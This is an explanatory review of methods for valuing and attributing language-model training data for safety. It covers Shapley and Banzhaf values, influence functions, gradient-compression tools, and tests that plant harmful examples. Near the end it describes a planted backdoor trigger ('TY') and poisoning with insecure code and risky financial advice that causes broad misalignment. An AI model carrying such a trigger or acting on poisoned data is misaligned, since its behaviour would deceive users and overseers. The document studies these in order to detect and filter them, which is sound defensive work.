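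On four text-classification datasets, FreeShap's values for BERT, an older language model, had rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73 with those from Monte Carlo retraining. Retraining was so slow that the comparison used only 500 training examples per dataset and covered the values of 50.

They also placed each of 50 examples in five training sets drawn from the same task and checked whether its value kept the same sign. With sets of 500, leave-one-out values changed sign for 86% to 98% of the examples, depending on the task, and Shapley values for 18% to 56%. With sets of 2,000, Shapley values changed sign for 44% to 66%. Shapley values were usually steadier, but in the larger sets, about half the examples still switched between helpful and harmful depending on the rest of the training data.

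FreeShap covers classification, in which the model picks one of a few labels. Wang, Lin and colleagues left text generation to future work. As published, the method could value a red-team example by how it affects a model's choice between the labels "refuse" and "comply", but not by how it affects the answers a model writes.

### Adding up values over one training run

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) avoids retraining by changing the quantity being estimated. Each training step updates the model using a small batch of examples. The paper defines a Shapley value for each example in that step, based on how the loss on a validation example would have changed if the update had used only part of the batch. An example's In-Run Data Shapley value is the sum of these values over the whole run.

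A single step moves the parameters very little, so simple formulas approximate the change in loss well. If a fall in loss counts as positive, the value of example z for one step is about

η ∇L(z′) · ∇L(z) − (η²/2) ∇L(z)ᵀ H Σ ∇L(zⱼ),

where η is the learning rate, z′ is the validation example, H is the Hessian of its loss, and the sum runs over the batch. The part before the minus sign is the TracIn score, which gives every near-duplicate full credit. The part after the minus sign reduces an example's credit when the rest of the batch pushes the parameters the same way and the loss curves upwards in that direction.

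Examples share credit this way only within a batch. Suppose one step is enough to learn to resist family A, and the three near-duplicates fall in different batches. The one the run reaches first gets all 50 points, and the other two get none. An ordinary Shapley value averages over orders, but this one depends on the order the run used. Wang, Mittal and colleagues consider it an advantage that the values describe one specific model, but it is a drawback for a developer planning the next training run.

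The simpler version takes barely longer than ordinary training, because it uses quantities that training computes anyway. Wang, Mittal and colleagues used both versions while training GPT2-small on about 10 billion tokens of text. The more accurate version gave about 16% of the texts negative values. When the researchers removed those texts and retrained the model, it needed about 25% fewer steps to reach a given test loss. Filtering by influence functions worked slightly less well. The experiment measured how well the model predicted text, and its main focus was finding data that slowed learning.

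A developer also has to choose the validation data before training starts. If someone discovers a new kind of jailbreak afterwards, the developer has to train again to calculate each example's value against it, or approximate that value from saved checkpoints.

The formula above assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with the Adam optimiser. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, derive a version for Adam. Its values had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual effects of single training steps, compared with 0.84 for the original formula.

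They then trained a small classifier on 5,000 movie-review sentences, removed the lowest-valued sentences, and retrained. Removing the lowest-valued 10% gave 88.8% accuracy, compared with 87.0% after random removal. At 20%, accuracy was 87.2% compared with 86.8%, a difference of about three of the 872 validation sentences. These results are averages over only three seeds, so the larger advantage at 10% is more convincing than the one at 20%.

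### Noisy training and the Banzhaf value

A Shapley value is an average of small differences between the scores of trained models, and those scores change with the random seed. Wang and Jia estimated leave-one-out and Shapley values for 20 images in an image-classification dataset five times, changing only the seed. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out values and 0.038 for Shapley values, so the rankings from different runs were almost unrelated.

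Ding and colleagues also used retraining to estimate Shapley values under plain gradient descent and under Adam. They found a correlation of 0.058 between the two sets of estimates and concluded that an example's value depends on the optimiser. That may well be true, but the low correlation is weak evidence for it if two runs with the same optimiser agree no better than Wang and Jia's did.

Shapley values are sensitive to noise partly because they give every set size the same total weight. Only one set is empty and only one contains all the other examples, so each of these two sets gets 1/n of the weight, and the noise in its score can't be averaged out over other sets of the same size. Leave-one-out values are worse in this respect, since they put all the weight on a single set.

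Wang and Jia therefore proposed using the *Banzhaf value*, which comes from the study of voting power. It averages an example's marginal value over all sets of the other examples, weighting every set equally. They prove that, of all the semivalues, it tolerates the largest errors in the scores before two clearly different examples can swap ranks. They call this tolerance the "safety margin", a term unrelated to how safely a model behaves.

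The Banzhaf value is also easier to estimate. A developer can train models on random subsets, including each example with probability one half, and compare the average score of the models that trained on example i with the average score of the others. Every training run then contributes to the estimate for every example.

The drawback is in how it values redundant examples. In a large dataset, nearly all subsets contain close to half of the examples, so very few leave out every copy of a heavily duplicated example. If blocking family A is worth 50 points and any one copy is enough to block it, the value of a single copy is as follows.

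| Copies in the dataset | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 0 | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.1 |

With ten copies, the Banzhaf values add up to about 1 point, although deleting all ten would lower the score by 50. A developer with a very redundant safety dataset would have to choose between Shapley values, which noise can distort, and Banzhaf values, which nearly repeat leave-one-out's mistake of giving duplicates no credit.

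### Why the highest-valued examples can make a poor set

Shrinking a dataset by keeping the examples with the highest Shapley values can work worse than choosing examples at random. Suppose the validation set has 60 prompts from family A and 20 from family B. Two near-duplicates each teach the model to resist family A, and a third example teaches it to resist family B. Their Shapley values are 30, 30 and 20. If a developer keeps the top two, which are the near-duplicates, the model answers 60 prompts safely. Either of the other pairs gives 80, so a random pair gives 73 on average.

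*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) found that selecting examples by their Shapley values works well when the dataset contains noisy or low-quality examples but can otherwise be no better than random. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) build on this finding in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*. They attribute the weak results to two problems. A single value doesn't show which validation prompts an example helps with, and adding up the values doesn't account for what the chosen set already covers.

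Their method, NASH, keeps a separate Shapley value for each validation prompt. This requires no extra training, because overall accuracy is just the average of the results on individual prompts. NASH then builds the set one example at a time, always adding the example that most increases

Σ −exp(−λs).

The sum is over the validation prompts, and s is the total value of the examples chosen so far for each prompt. The exponential flattens as s grows, so more value on a prompt that those examples already handle adds little. λ controls how quickly the exponential flattens.

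In the example with 80 prompts, each near-duplicate has a value of 0.5 for every family-A prompt, and the third example has a value of 1 for every family-B prompt. With λ = 2, NASH picks a near-duplicate first. Adding the other near-duplicate would then raise the objective by 14.0, and adding the family-B example would raise it by 17.3, so NASH adds the family-B example and ends up with a good pair. With λ = 1, the increases are 14.3 for the near-duplicate and 12.6 for the family-B example, so NASH picks both near-duplicates, the same mistake the simple ranking makes. Tian and colleagues report that the choice of λ made little difference in their experiments.

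Tian and colleagues tested NASH with logistic regression on three tabular datasets (Wind, Pol and Phoneme) and with ridge regression on two more. They also fine-tuned BERT to classify movie reviews and detect paraphrases, and Llama-2-7B to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the main tests, NASH beat both random selection and ordinary Shapley selection at every set size, and ordinary Shapley selection was sometimes worse than random. Ordinary Shapley selection did better on some of the language tasks, where they believe the data vary more in quality, and improved further when they added wrong labels, but NASH still beat it. All of these tasks involved classifying text or predicting numbers, and none of the measures concerned safety.

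An earlier experiment by Wang, Lin and colleagues shows how well random selection can work. When they trained BERT on 2% of a movie-review dataset, the examples with the highest FreeShap values raised accuracy by 19.5 percentage points over the model without fine-tuning, and random examples raised it by 19.7. With 10% of the data, the gains were 22.2 points for FreeShap and 15.3 for random selection. But random selection had gained 20.2 points with 8% of the data, so chance probably explains some of the gap at 10%.

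A safety dataset that a developer has checked consists mostly of sound refusals, so it is closer to the clean datasets on which Shapley selection does poorly. This holds even if Shapley values would have found any mislabelled examples before the check.

### Valuing whole sources

Shapley values are much easier to compute with fewer participants, so a developer could value whole datasets instead of single examples. This would at least help the developer decide which supplier or collection method to keep.

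Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) applied data Shapley to preference data in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*. In preference data, each prompt comes with a preferred answer and a rejected one. They split UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, into nine sources. Training a separate model on every combination of sources would take 511 runs, but they trained only nine models, one per source, and estimated the rest.

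The estimate relies on a property of direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods, which train a model to favour the preferred answer more strongly than a reference model does. If a developer trains on the sources one after another, uses the latest model as the reference each time, and optimises perfectly at every stage, then each source shifts the log-probabilities of answers by a fixed amount. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues score an answer for any combination of sources by adding those sources' shifts to the original model's log-probability. Real training isn't perfect, so they compared these estimates with models trained on several sources in sequence. Across four families of small models, the errors were at most twice the differences between runs with different seeds.

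The values apply to training on one source after another, but developers often pool their data, which changes the effect of redundant sources. If three sources are identical, sequential training shifts the log-probabilities three times, while adding exact copies to a pooled dataset leaves the ideal solution unchanged.

For each combination of sources in this study, the researchers used the estimated scores to pick one answer per prompt from a fixed list, and three general-purpose reward models rated the answers. The study did not measure safety, but a developer could do so by replacing the reward models with a safety classifier. The method would still only score existing answers, so it cannot produce the new ones needed to calculate an ordinary attack success rate.

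### Using examples in the prompt instead of training on them

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, use no training. They put one example in the prompt as a demonstration and measure how much it changes the log-probability of the recorded response to a similar example. Each example has 15 such neighbours. On 200 examples from HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, the ranking of the neighbours had an average correlation of 0.66 with a fuller Shapley calculation that used many demonstrations at once. The correlation between two halves of the fuller calculation was only 0.73, so using one demonstration at a time loses little accuracy.

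Both calculations measure how useful an example is as a demonstration, which may differ from its effect in fine-tuning. The shortcut also measures only what an example adds to an empty prompt. In the four-example case, it would give each near-duplicate the full 50 points, so it loses the sharing of credit that distinguishes Shapley values from simpler scores. Song and colleagues protect rare examples with a separate rule against deleting prompts that have few close neighbours.

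Song and colleagues applied the method to HH-RLHF, a public dataset of 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. The Shapley-like score, which measures how much a pair helps the model predict its neighbours' labels, was no better than random selection at finding errors. The reverse measure, how much the neighbours change the prediction of the pair's own label, worked better. The researchers flagged the pairs with extreme scores and had a language model compare each with its most contradictory neighbour. The language model judged 32.4% of the flagged pairs faulty, compared with 14.9% of random ones. Some of the errors were "safety inversions", in which raters had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal.

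The audit therefore found some examples likely to damage safety, but it did not rank sound refusals by how much they help. Song and colleagues also retrained a 9-billion-parameter model after reversing or deleting the pairs that the judge had faulted. The model's preferences matched the raters' labels on 68.96% of the test pairs, up from 68.45% with the original data. Each figure comes from a single training run. The test pairs cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the small gain could have come from either. The experiment did not measure attack success or over-refusal.

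## What the calculations cost

### Exact values

Calculating leave-one-out or Shapley values exactly takes far more computing than training the model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,400 examples, half of them harmful prompts with safe responses and half harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Two passes over the data on eight Nvidia H20 chips took 0.99 GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) in total. Retraining the model once for each example, with that example left out, would take about 2,400 GPU-hours, or twelve days on the same eight chips.

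Estimating Shapley values from a single random order also takes 2,400 runs. The training sets range from one example to all 2,400 and average half the full size, so one order takes about half as much compute as leave-one-out. A stable estimate needs many orders, since halving the random error takes four times as many.

| Calculation for 2,400 examples | Training runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 0.99 |
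| Leave-one-out, one seed | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Leave-one-out, 50 seeds | 120,000 | 119,000 |
| Shapley, one order | 2,400 | 1,190 |
| Shapley, 1,000 orders | 2.4 million | 1.19 million |

These figures are based on the assumption that training time is proportional to the number of examples. They don't include the time each model would spend answering test prompts.

Stopping each order early saves a lot of compute, because the last training sets in an order are the largest. If the developer stops after 240 examples, training takes about 1% of the compute for a full order, or 12 GPU-hours. A thousand orders would still take 12,000 GPU-hours and produce 240,000 models to test.

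Larger datasets need more runs, and each run takes longer. Li and colleagues give 289.2 GPU-hours for one fine-tuning run on WildJailbreak's 262,000 examples. Calculating leave-one-out values for that dataset by retraining once per example would take about 76 million GPU-hours.

### Computing and storing gradients

Computing influence scores requires no retraining, and the compute needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples. In the OLMo 3 filtering experiment, EK-FAC took about two hours on eight H200 GPUs (about 16 GPU-hours) to score 25,000 fine-tuning documents for a 7-billion-parameter model. Most of that time went into estimating the curvature. The estimate depends on the training data and not on the behaviour under study, so the researchers could reuse it for every behaviour.

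EK-FAC recomputes the training gradients for each new batch of targets. In *LoRIF*'s tests on GPT2-small, with about 233,000 training sequences, this took 20 hours for 487 targets. Saving the gradients would avoid the repetition but require a lot of storage. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the full gradients of a 7-billion-parameter model for 10,000 examples would fill about 140 terabytes.

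Random projection makes it feasible to store the gradients, but they still take up a lot of space. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, an earlier projection method called LoGRA needed 1,639 GiB of storage and took 782 seconds to score the training data against 1,000 targets. On GPT2-small, 96% of the scoring time was spent loading the gradients. *LoRIF* compresses each projected gradient further, which cut storage for the OLMo model to 81 GiB and scoring time to 36 seconds.

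The compression reduced accuracy somewhat. One extra training step on LoGRA's top-ranked examples raised the probability of the target response by 0.546%, compared with 0.495% for *LoRIF*'s. When *LoRIF* used some of the saved space for a larger projection, the increase was 0.986% and the index took up 647 GiB. Building any such index still requires computing a gradient for every training example once.

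### How SimpleLoRIF saves time

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) simplified this method to look for examples that damage safety. The simplified version, SimpleLoRIF, processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, about 70 times as many per GPU-hour as EK-FAC processed in the OLMo experiment. Much of the difference is due to model size, because SimpleLoRIF's gradients came from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

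For each token, SimpleLoRIF uses random projection to shorten a layer's inputs and its error signal to 32 numbers each, then multiplies the two lists together to form a 32-by-32 table. Adding up these tables over all the tokens gives a compressed gradient with 1,024 entries. SimpleLoRIF then finds the two lists of 32 numbers whose product comes closest to the compressed gradient, and stores only those 64 numbers, called a rank-one factor. To compare a training example with a target, it multiplies the dot product of their first lists by the dot product of their second lists, and adds up the results over the layers.

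All of this follows *LoRIF*. The first simplification is to drop the curvature term, so the score resembles TracIn's.

The second simplification shortens the gradient calculation. A forward pass runs the text through the model, and a backward pass works back from the output to find how each parameter affected the loss. The backward pass normally takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Language models are built from repeated units called blocks, and SimpleLoRIF runs the backward pass through only the last four. This skips most of the backward pass and frees memory for larger batches. Reddy and colleagues report a 91.53% speedup over using every block.

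They chose four blocks by testing how well gradient similarity predicted which problems in a mathematics benchmark a model would newly solve after training. Four blocks scored 0.684 and two scored 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using six or eight blocks added little. The signal was modest, and results on mathematics problems are weak evidence about which blocks matter for refusals.

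Reddy and colleagues argue that they can drop the curvature because they only need to rank examples, but curvature can change the ranking. *LoRIF* tested this on GPT2-small by retraining models on random subsets of the data and predicting their outputs from the summed scores of the examples in each subset. With the same projected gradients, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.312 for LoGRA, which uses curvature, and 0.058 for plain dot products. The gap was smaller on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, where a training step on the top-ranked examples raised the target's probability by 0.546% with curvature and 0.411% without. The better argument for SimpleLoRIF is that attacks succeeded less often on models retrained without the examples it flagged.

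The simplified scores no longer estimate the size of an example's effect. Reddy and colleagues say they don't need to predict how removing an example would change the loss, or to compare the size of scores between models. But a developer does need the size of both effects to judge whether a refusal example prevents enough harmful answers to justify the needless refusals it causes.

### Estimates from forward passes alone

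Backward passes also use a lot of memory, because the model has to keep its intermediate results until the pass reaches them. *Zeroth-order* methods avoid this by changing the parameters slightly and measuring how the loss changes.

*ZOIF* (He, Jiang et al., 2026) shifts the parameters in 30 random directions and combines the changes in loss into an estimate of the target's average gradient. It then adjusts this estimate for curvature to get a single direction for every training example. Finally, it measures each example's loss before and after a small step in that direction. The step makes the target responses less likely, so the examples whose loss rises most should help the target most.

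The last stage takes two forward passes per example, while computing a gradient requires about as much computation as three forward passes. In a test with 200,000 examples and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, this stage took 40 hours, compared with 43 for the version that uses gradients. But the first two stages took between 4 and 7 hours, compared with less than half an hour for the gradient version, so the method saved no time overall. It did reduce peak memory from 15.5 to 13.0 GB in the last stage, and from 34.4 to 13.3 GB in one version of the curvature step.

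He and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the 10,000 examples that each method ranked highest. A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 52.0 across three benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension with the best forward-only version, 51.7 with LESS, 50.6 with TRAK and 49.7 with random examples. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 45.7 with TRAK, 44.5 with LESS and 44.0 with the best forward-only version. Doing without exact gradients therefore lowered scores on these general skills little or not at all, but He and colleagues did not test refusals.

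Ran and colleagues use only the output layer's gradient. At each token, this gradient is the product of the error in the model's predicted word probabilities and the model's final internal representation of the text. Both are available after a forward pass. They keep the error only for the 128 most likely tokens and the correct one, which preserves 99.6% of its squared size. Their index was 28 to 112 times smaller than that of RapidIn, another compressed-gradient method, and they applied their method to models with up to 32 billion parameters.

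The method ignores what training changes outside the output layer. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, the output layer's squared gradient was 27.8 times the average for the other layers, but because there are 64 other layers, it made up only about 30% of the total.

Scores from the output layer can also favour shared wording over shared meaning. For a sentence about a cat sleeping on a blanket, the word-based part of Ran and colleagues' score ranked a phrase about cat food and blanket orders above "Feline dozing on coverlet". A second part, which accounts for word meanings, reversed the order. This matters for safety data because unrelated refusals often share stock phrases.

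### Small proxy models

A developer can also compute the scores on a small model and use them to choose data for a larger one. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) found that this works when the two models have similar architectures, but that accuracy can fall substantially when the architectures differ, even if the models are about the same size. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a small text encoder to reproduce the rankings from a language model's gradients. The encoder processes examples 18 times faster than the quickest comparable proxy, but it also learns any errors in the original rankings.

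Luo and colleagues ranked examples with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model and used the ranking to decide which training responses to rewrite for three other models. This sometimes had a weaker effect than using each model's own ranking, and sometimes a stronger one. For bad advice that damages safety, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* found that a model's own scores generally worked best for filtering. Scores from other models were still somewhat predictive, but within one family of Qwen models, scores from larger models were not consistently better.

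A proxy can also be too small. Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients from Qwen coding models could distinguish insecure from secure code by their similarity to harmful answers. The score, where 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.507 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion. Yet a model of about the smallest size was good enough for their main safety filter, so a proxy that fails at one task may work for another. The developer has to retrain the larger model to find out whether the proxy works for a given task.

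### Why checking costs more than scoring

Retraining accounted for most of the cost and time in the OLMo 3 experiment, even though the researchers had made it cheaper by training LoRA matrices on 1% of the original data. With four families of scoring methods, seven behaviours and two removal fractions, trying every combination once takes 56 runs, not counting random controls or repeated seeds.

In *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026), which studies how training on one source of data affects performance on others, fine-tuning on 6,000 examples and evaluating the result took between 0.47 and 1.22 GPU-hours on an H100 or H200. At that rate, a developer would need roughly 5 to 12 GPU-hours to test a ranking of 6,000 examples by deleting the highest-ranked 10% in five runs and a random 10% in five more. Scoring the examples would take about 4 GPU-hours at the OLMo experiment's rate for EK-FAC, or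 three minutes at SimpleLoRIF's rate. The comparison is rough because the models and text lengths differ, and ten runs are a small test of a single ranking.

Using fewer runs makes the results less reliable. On a 32-billion-parameter model, *A helps B while B hurts A* repeatedly drew different sets of runs and measured the gain from each. The standard deviation of the gain was 0.33 percentage points with 24 runs, which took about 22 GPU-hours, and 1.76 points with eight.

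When someone discovers a new jailbreak, the developer needs new target gradients. Comparing them with the training data takes seconds or minutes with a stored index like *LoRIF*'s. The method in He et al. stores no gradients, so each new target requires another forward pass over every training example. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) does the heavy computation in advance, so later targets need only forward passes.

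A new model usually also requires new training gradients, unless the developer trusts a proxy. *Two to Tango* (2026) lists parts of several safe fine-tuning methods, such as a trained selector, that developers can reuse on the same data or model family. Li and colleagues avoid needing new gradients by choosing prompts that cover many safety-related features, which they identify with one fixed model. This takes 10.7 milliseconds per prompt on one H20, or less than four minutes for 19,000 prompts, but it measures the variety of the prompts, not their effect on the model being trained.

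Retraining is harder to reuse, because a test that deletes the highest-ranked examples needs new training runs for every ranking. A developer can instead retrain on random subsets, as *LoRIF* did with GPT2-small, and keep the resulting models. As long as the starting model and dataset stay the same, the developer can reuse these models to test any method's scores against any later safety target, and only has to run the new test prompts.

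## Tests that plant known harmful examples

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so many researchers first check a score with a *planted-example test*, which needs only one training run. They mix known harmful examples into a harmless dataset and fine-tune a model on the mixture. They then choose a target, usually a set of harmful answers, and score every training example by how much it contributed to that target. The researchers know which examples they planted, and these should rank highest if the score works. The test measures how well a score finds examples that damage safety, which is only part of what a developer with a red-team dataset wants to know.

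### AUC and auPRC

The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose a score ranks ten examples, and the two harmful ones come first and fourth. The first ranks above all eight harmless examples and the fourth ranks above six, so the harmful example ranks higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.875. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

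A common way to calculate the *auPRC* (area under the precision–recall curve) is to average the precision at each harmful example in the ranking. Precision is the share of examples up to that point that are harmful. If the only two harmful examples rank first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at first place and 2/4 at fourth, so the auPRC is 0.75. In a large dataset, a random ranking gives an auPRC of about the share of harmful examples in the data.

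AUC and auPRC can differ widely when harmful examples are rare. If ten harmful examples rank 91st to 100th out of 1,000, the AUC is 0.91 but the auPRC is only 0.06. A developer who deleted the top 100 would remove 90 harmless examples along with the ten harmful ones.

### Influence functions on rare harmful data

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues took 20 prompts from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and had a small model without safety training answer them. They mixed these examples with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones. Training on even the mixture with 230 harmless examples raised Llama-2-7B's attack success rate from 0.24% to about 90%. For each harmful test answer, they checked whether the top-ranked training example was one of the planted 20.

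One study tested a plain dot product of gradients and two influence functions, LiSSA and DataInf, which approximate the inverse Hessian in different ways. When half the training data was harmful, the methods ranked a planted example first for 82.5% to 95% of the test answers. When 8% was harmful, they did so for 10% to 21% of answers on Mistral-7B and at most 7.3% on Llama. A random pick would succeed 8% of the time. The dot product and LiSSA did far worse than that on Llama, at 0.1% and 0.3%. In one error, DataInf ranked advice on recycling paper first for an answer about insider trading.

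Representation similarity, a simpler method that compares the model's internal representations of two texts without using gradients, did much better. Its top example was a planted one 96% to 98% of the time in the most diluted mixture. It was worse at finding the rest, and its top 20 contained 51% of the planted examples on Llama and only 16% on Mistral. Its match for the insider-trading answer was a guide to identity theft. Both prompts began by asking for step-by-step instructions, so shared wording may explain part of its success.

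Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure partly to damping. If the loss curves in only a few directions, the damped inverse Hessian multiplies nearly every direction by 1/λ, where λ is the damping term, and so ranks examples much as a plain dot product would. LiSSA's accuracy was almost identical to the dot product's in five of six comparisons. But the training examples produce the curvature, so their gradients tend to lie in the few curved directions, where dividing by the curvature can still change the ranking unless the damping is much larger than the curvature.

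They also found that the accuracy of the gradient-based scores was unstable during fine-tuning, while representation similarity stayed accurate. To support their objection that parameter changes don't track behaviour, they showed that fine-tuning on harmless data moved Llama's parameters as far as fine-tuning on harmful data, but only the harmful data made attacks succeed. This is weak evidence against influence scores, because they also depend on the direction in which the parameters move.

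### Representation gradient tracing

The same team later identified another cause, which is that raw dot products favour short responses. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted 250 harmful examples among 4,750 from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Normalising the gradients layer by layer raised TracIn's auPRC from 0.12 to 0.33 on Llama-2-7B and from 0.17 to 0.59 on Llama-3-8B.

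LESS, which uses cosine similarity to avoid this bias, had an auPRC between 0.59 and 0.73. At least 90% of its ten highest-ranked examples were harmful, but only 24% to 29% of its top 250 were. An ordinary influence function had an auPRC between 0.09 and 0.22, and a random ranking would score 0.05.

The team's own method, representation gradient tracing (RepT), scored between 0.997 and 1.000. RepT gives each example a signature made of two lists of numbers from one layer of the model. The first is the model's internal representation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the first token of the response, which shows how the representation would have to change for the model to begin that response. RepT scores each example by the cosine similarity between its signature and that of the harmful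 test answer.

By default, RepT uses the layer whose representations differ most from those of the layer before it, or the last layer if no layer stands out. Both halves of the signature helped, and averaging over all tokens made the results worse. RepT also worked on a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, where 98.5% of its top 100 examples were harmful, compared with 38% for LESS.

These results are excellent, but half of the signature describes the prompt, so RepT partly searches for similar requests. The researchers compared it with other attribution methods, but not with a classifier that reads the examples. The harmless data consisted of ordinary instructions, so the test doesn't show whether RepT can distinguish a harmful answer from a refusal of the same request.

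### Adding refusals to the harmless data

Safety datasets contain many refusals to harmful requests. In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the harmless data includes such refusals. In each of three experiments, they planted between 66 and 97 harmful examples from a different source among 10,000 ordinary conversations. They then repeated each experiment with 66 to 121 refusals added. The table gives the average auPRC over the three sources.

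| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Wildguard (safety classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 (safety classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Representation similarity, 8B model | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, 8B model | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient dot product, 8B model | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| EK-FAC, 1B Llama model | 0.609 | 0.334 |

Without refusals, the best result came from representation similarity, which the benchmark uses as a simple baseline. Representation similarity and LESS scored closer together on the two smaller models, and each led on one. Classifier results also varied, with OpenAI's moderation tool scoring only 0.269.

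Adding refusals barely affected Wildguard and Llama Guard 3, but it sharply reduced the accuracy of representation similarity and the attribution methods. Many of the 100 examples that these methods ranked as most harmful were refusals. Jiao and colleagues blame the methods' sensitivity to style. A refusal and a harmful answer to similar prompts share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so their gradients can overlap even though one teaches the model to decline and the other to comply.

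This is the most relevant planted-example result for a developer with a red-team dataset. Deleting the examples with the highest harm scores could remove sound refusals. Treating a low harm score as a sign of safety value would be just as risky, because useful refusals could rank near the bottom.

The choice of target mattered even more than the refusals. The targets in the results above were held-out examples from the same source as the planted ones. When the researchers instead used harmful answers written by the fine-tuned model, LESS's auPRC on one source fell from 0.724 to 0.006, no better than chance. This test used a 1-billion-parameter model without added refusals. A developer investigating a safety failure usually starts from the model's own answer, so success with targets from the planted source may be a poor guide to how the method would perform in practice.

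### Using confirmed harmful examples as targets

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) had the same problem with long answers in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*. Most of the words in a harmful answer are innocuous, and their gradients outweigh those of the harmful parts. The paper's method, DABUF, uses Llama Guard 3 to pick fewer than 200 suspicious examples from the training data. People check these, and DABUF then compares the gradients of the training data with those of the confirmed harmful examples, much as LESS does.

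Pan and colleagues tested DABUF on about 41,600 ordinary conversations, with refusals and a few harmful examples mixed in. When the harmful examples were 97 from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, DABUF's area under the precision-recall curve (auPRC) was 0.520 on Llama-3-8B, and Wildguard's was 0.445. When they were 65 from XSTest-Response, Wildguard scored higher, at 0.859 to DABUF's 0.741. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the explicit harm in XSTest-Response, which resembles Wildguard's training data. Random guessing would score about 0.002 in both tests.

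The comparison on ToxicChat favours DABUF over Wildguard, because DABUF uses planted examples that people have already confirmed as its targets, and Wildguard does not. In DATE-LM, LESS used held-out targets and scored 0.258 on ToxicChat with refusals present, while Wildguard scored 0.551. The models and datasets differed somewhat, but much of DABUF's advantage may come from the human checks.

### Risky financial advice

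Before running the OLMo 3 filtering experiment, the researchers tested their methods on a mixture of 6,000 planted documents with risky financial advice, which can cause emergent misalignment, and 6,000 harmless conversations. They used each method to remove the 6,000 documents it ranked as most responsible for the misalignment, then retrained the model.

Besides EK-FAC, they used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to separate good answers from bad ones. They also had a language model score each document against a description of the behaviour.

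| Removal method | Risky-finance documents removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |

EK-FAC found clearly more of the bad documents than random selection did, but the improvement in behaviour was small. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions, or about 800 answers per model. The difference between EK-FAC and random removal was 1.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.7. Chance could easily explain this difference, even before allowing for variation between training runs. The results for the probe and the judge are far too large to attribute to chance.

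The number of bad documents a method removes does not fully predict how safe the retrained model will be. One activation-based method found slightly fewer bad documents than EK-FAC but reduced misalignment much more.

The judge did almost as well as the best possible result, removing all 6,000 bad documents, without using any information about how the model had trained. Its job was fairly easy because all the bad documents were about finance, while the harmless conversations covered general subjects, so even a filter that looked only at the topic might have done well. In the main OLMo 3 experiment, however, the same methods mostly did no better than random removal.

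### Harmful examples that look harmless

Attribution is more useful when the harm isn't apparent from reading an example. Reddy and colleagues' insecure-code test used 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. They ran it with two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on the insecure code, which had made the models broadly misaligned. The attribution targets were the models' harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

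Gradient similarity to the harmful answers separated insecure code from secure code with an AUC of 0.865 on a Mistral model and 0.604 on a Qwen model. Before the insecure-code training, the AUCs were 0.431 and 0.552. The Mistral result is impressive because the code and the harmful answers have almost nothing in common on the surface. On Qwen, the insecure example scored higher than the secure one in only about six pairs out of ten, so a filter based on the score would make many mistakes.

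Both models were trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones, so some of the separation could reflect whether an example was in the training data rather than how much it contributed to the harmful answers. Training on both kinds of code, as in an ordinary planted-example test, would help rule this out.

Another test of RepT used a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. The researchers put the token "TY" at the start of 250 of 5,000 prompts and changed the sentiment of the matching responses. RepT found the altered examples almost perfectly, while the other attribution methods had auPRCs of 0.04 to 0.11, where chance is 0.05. The trigger was identical in every planted example, which probably made the representations easier to match. Harmful examples without a common marker could be much harder to find.

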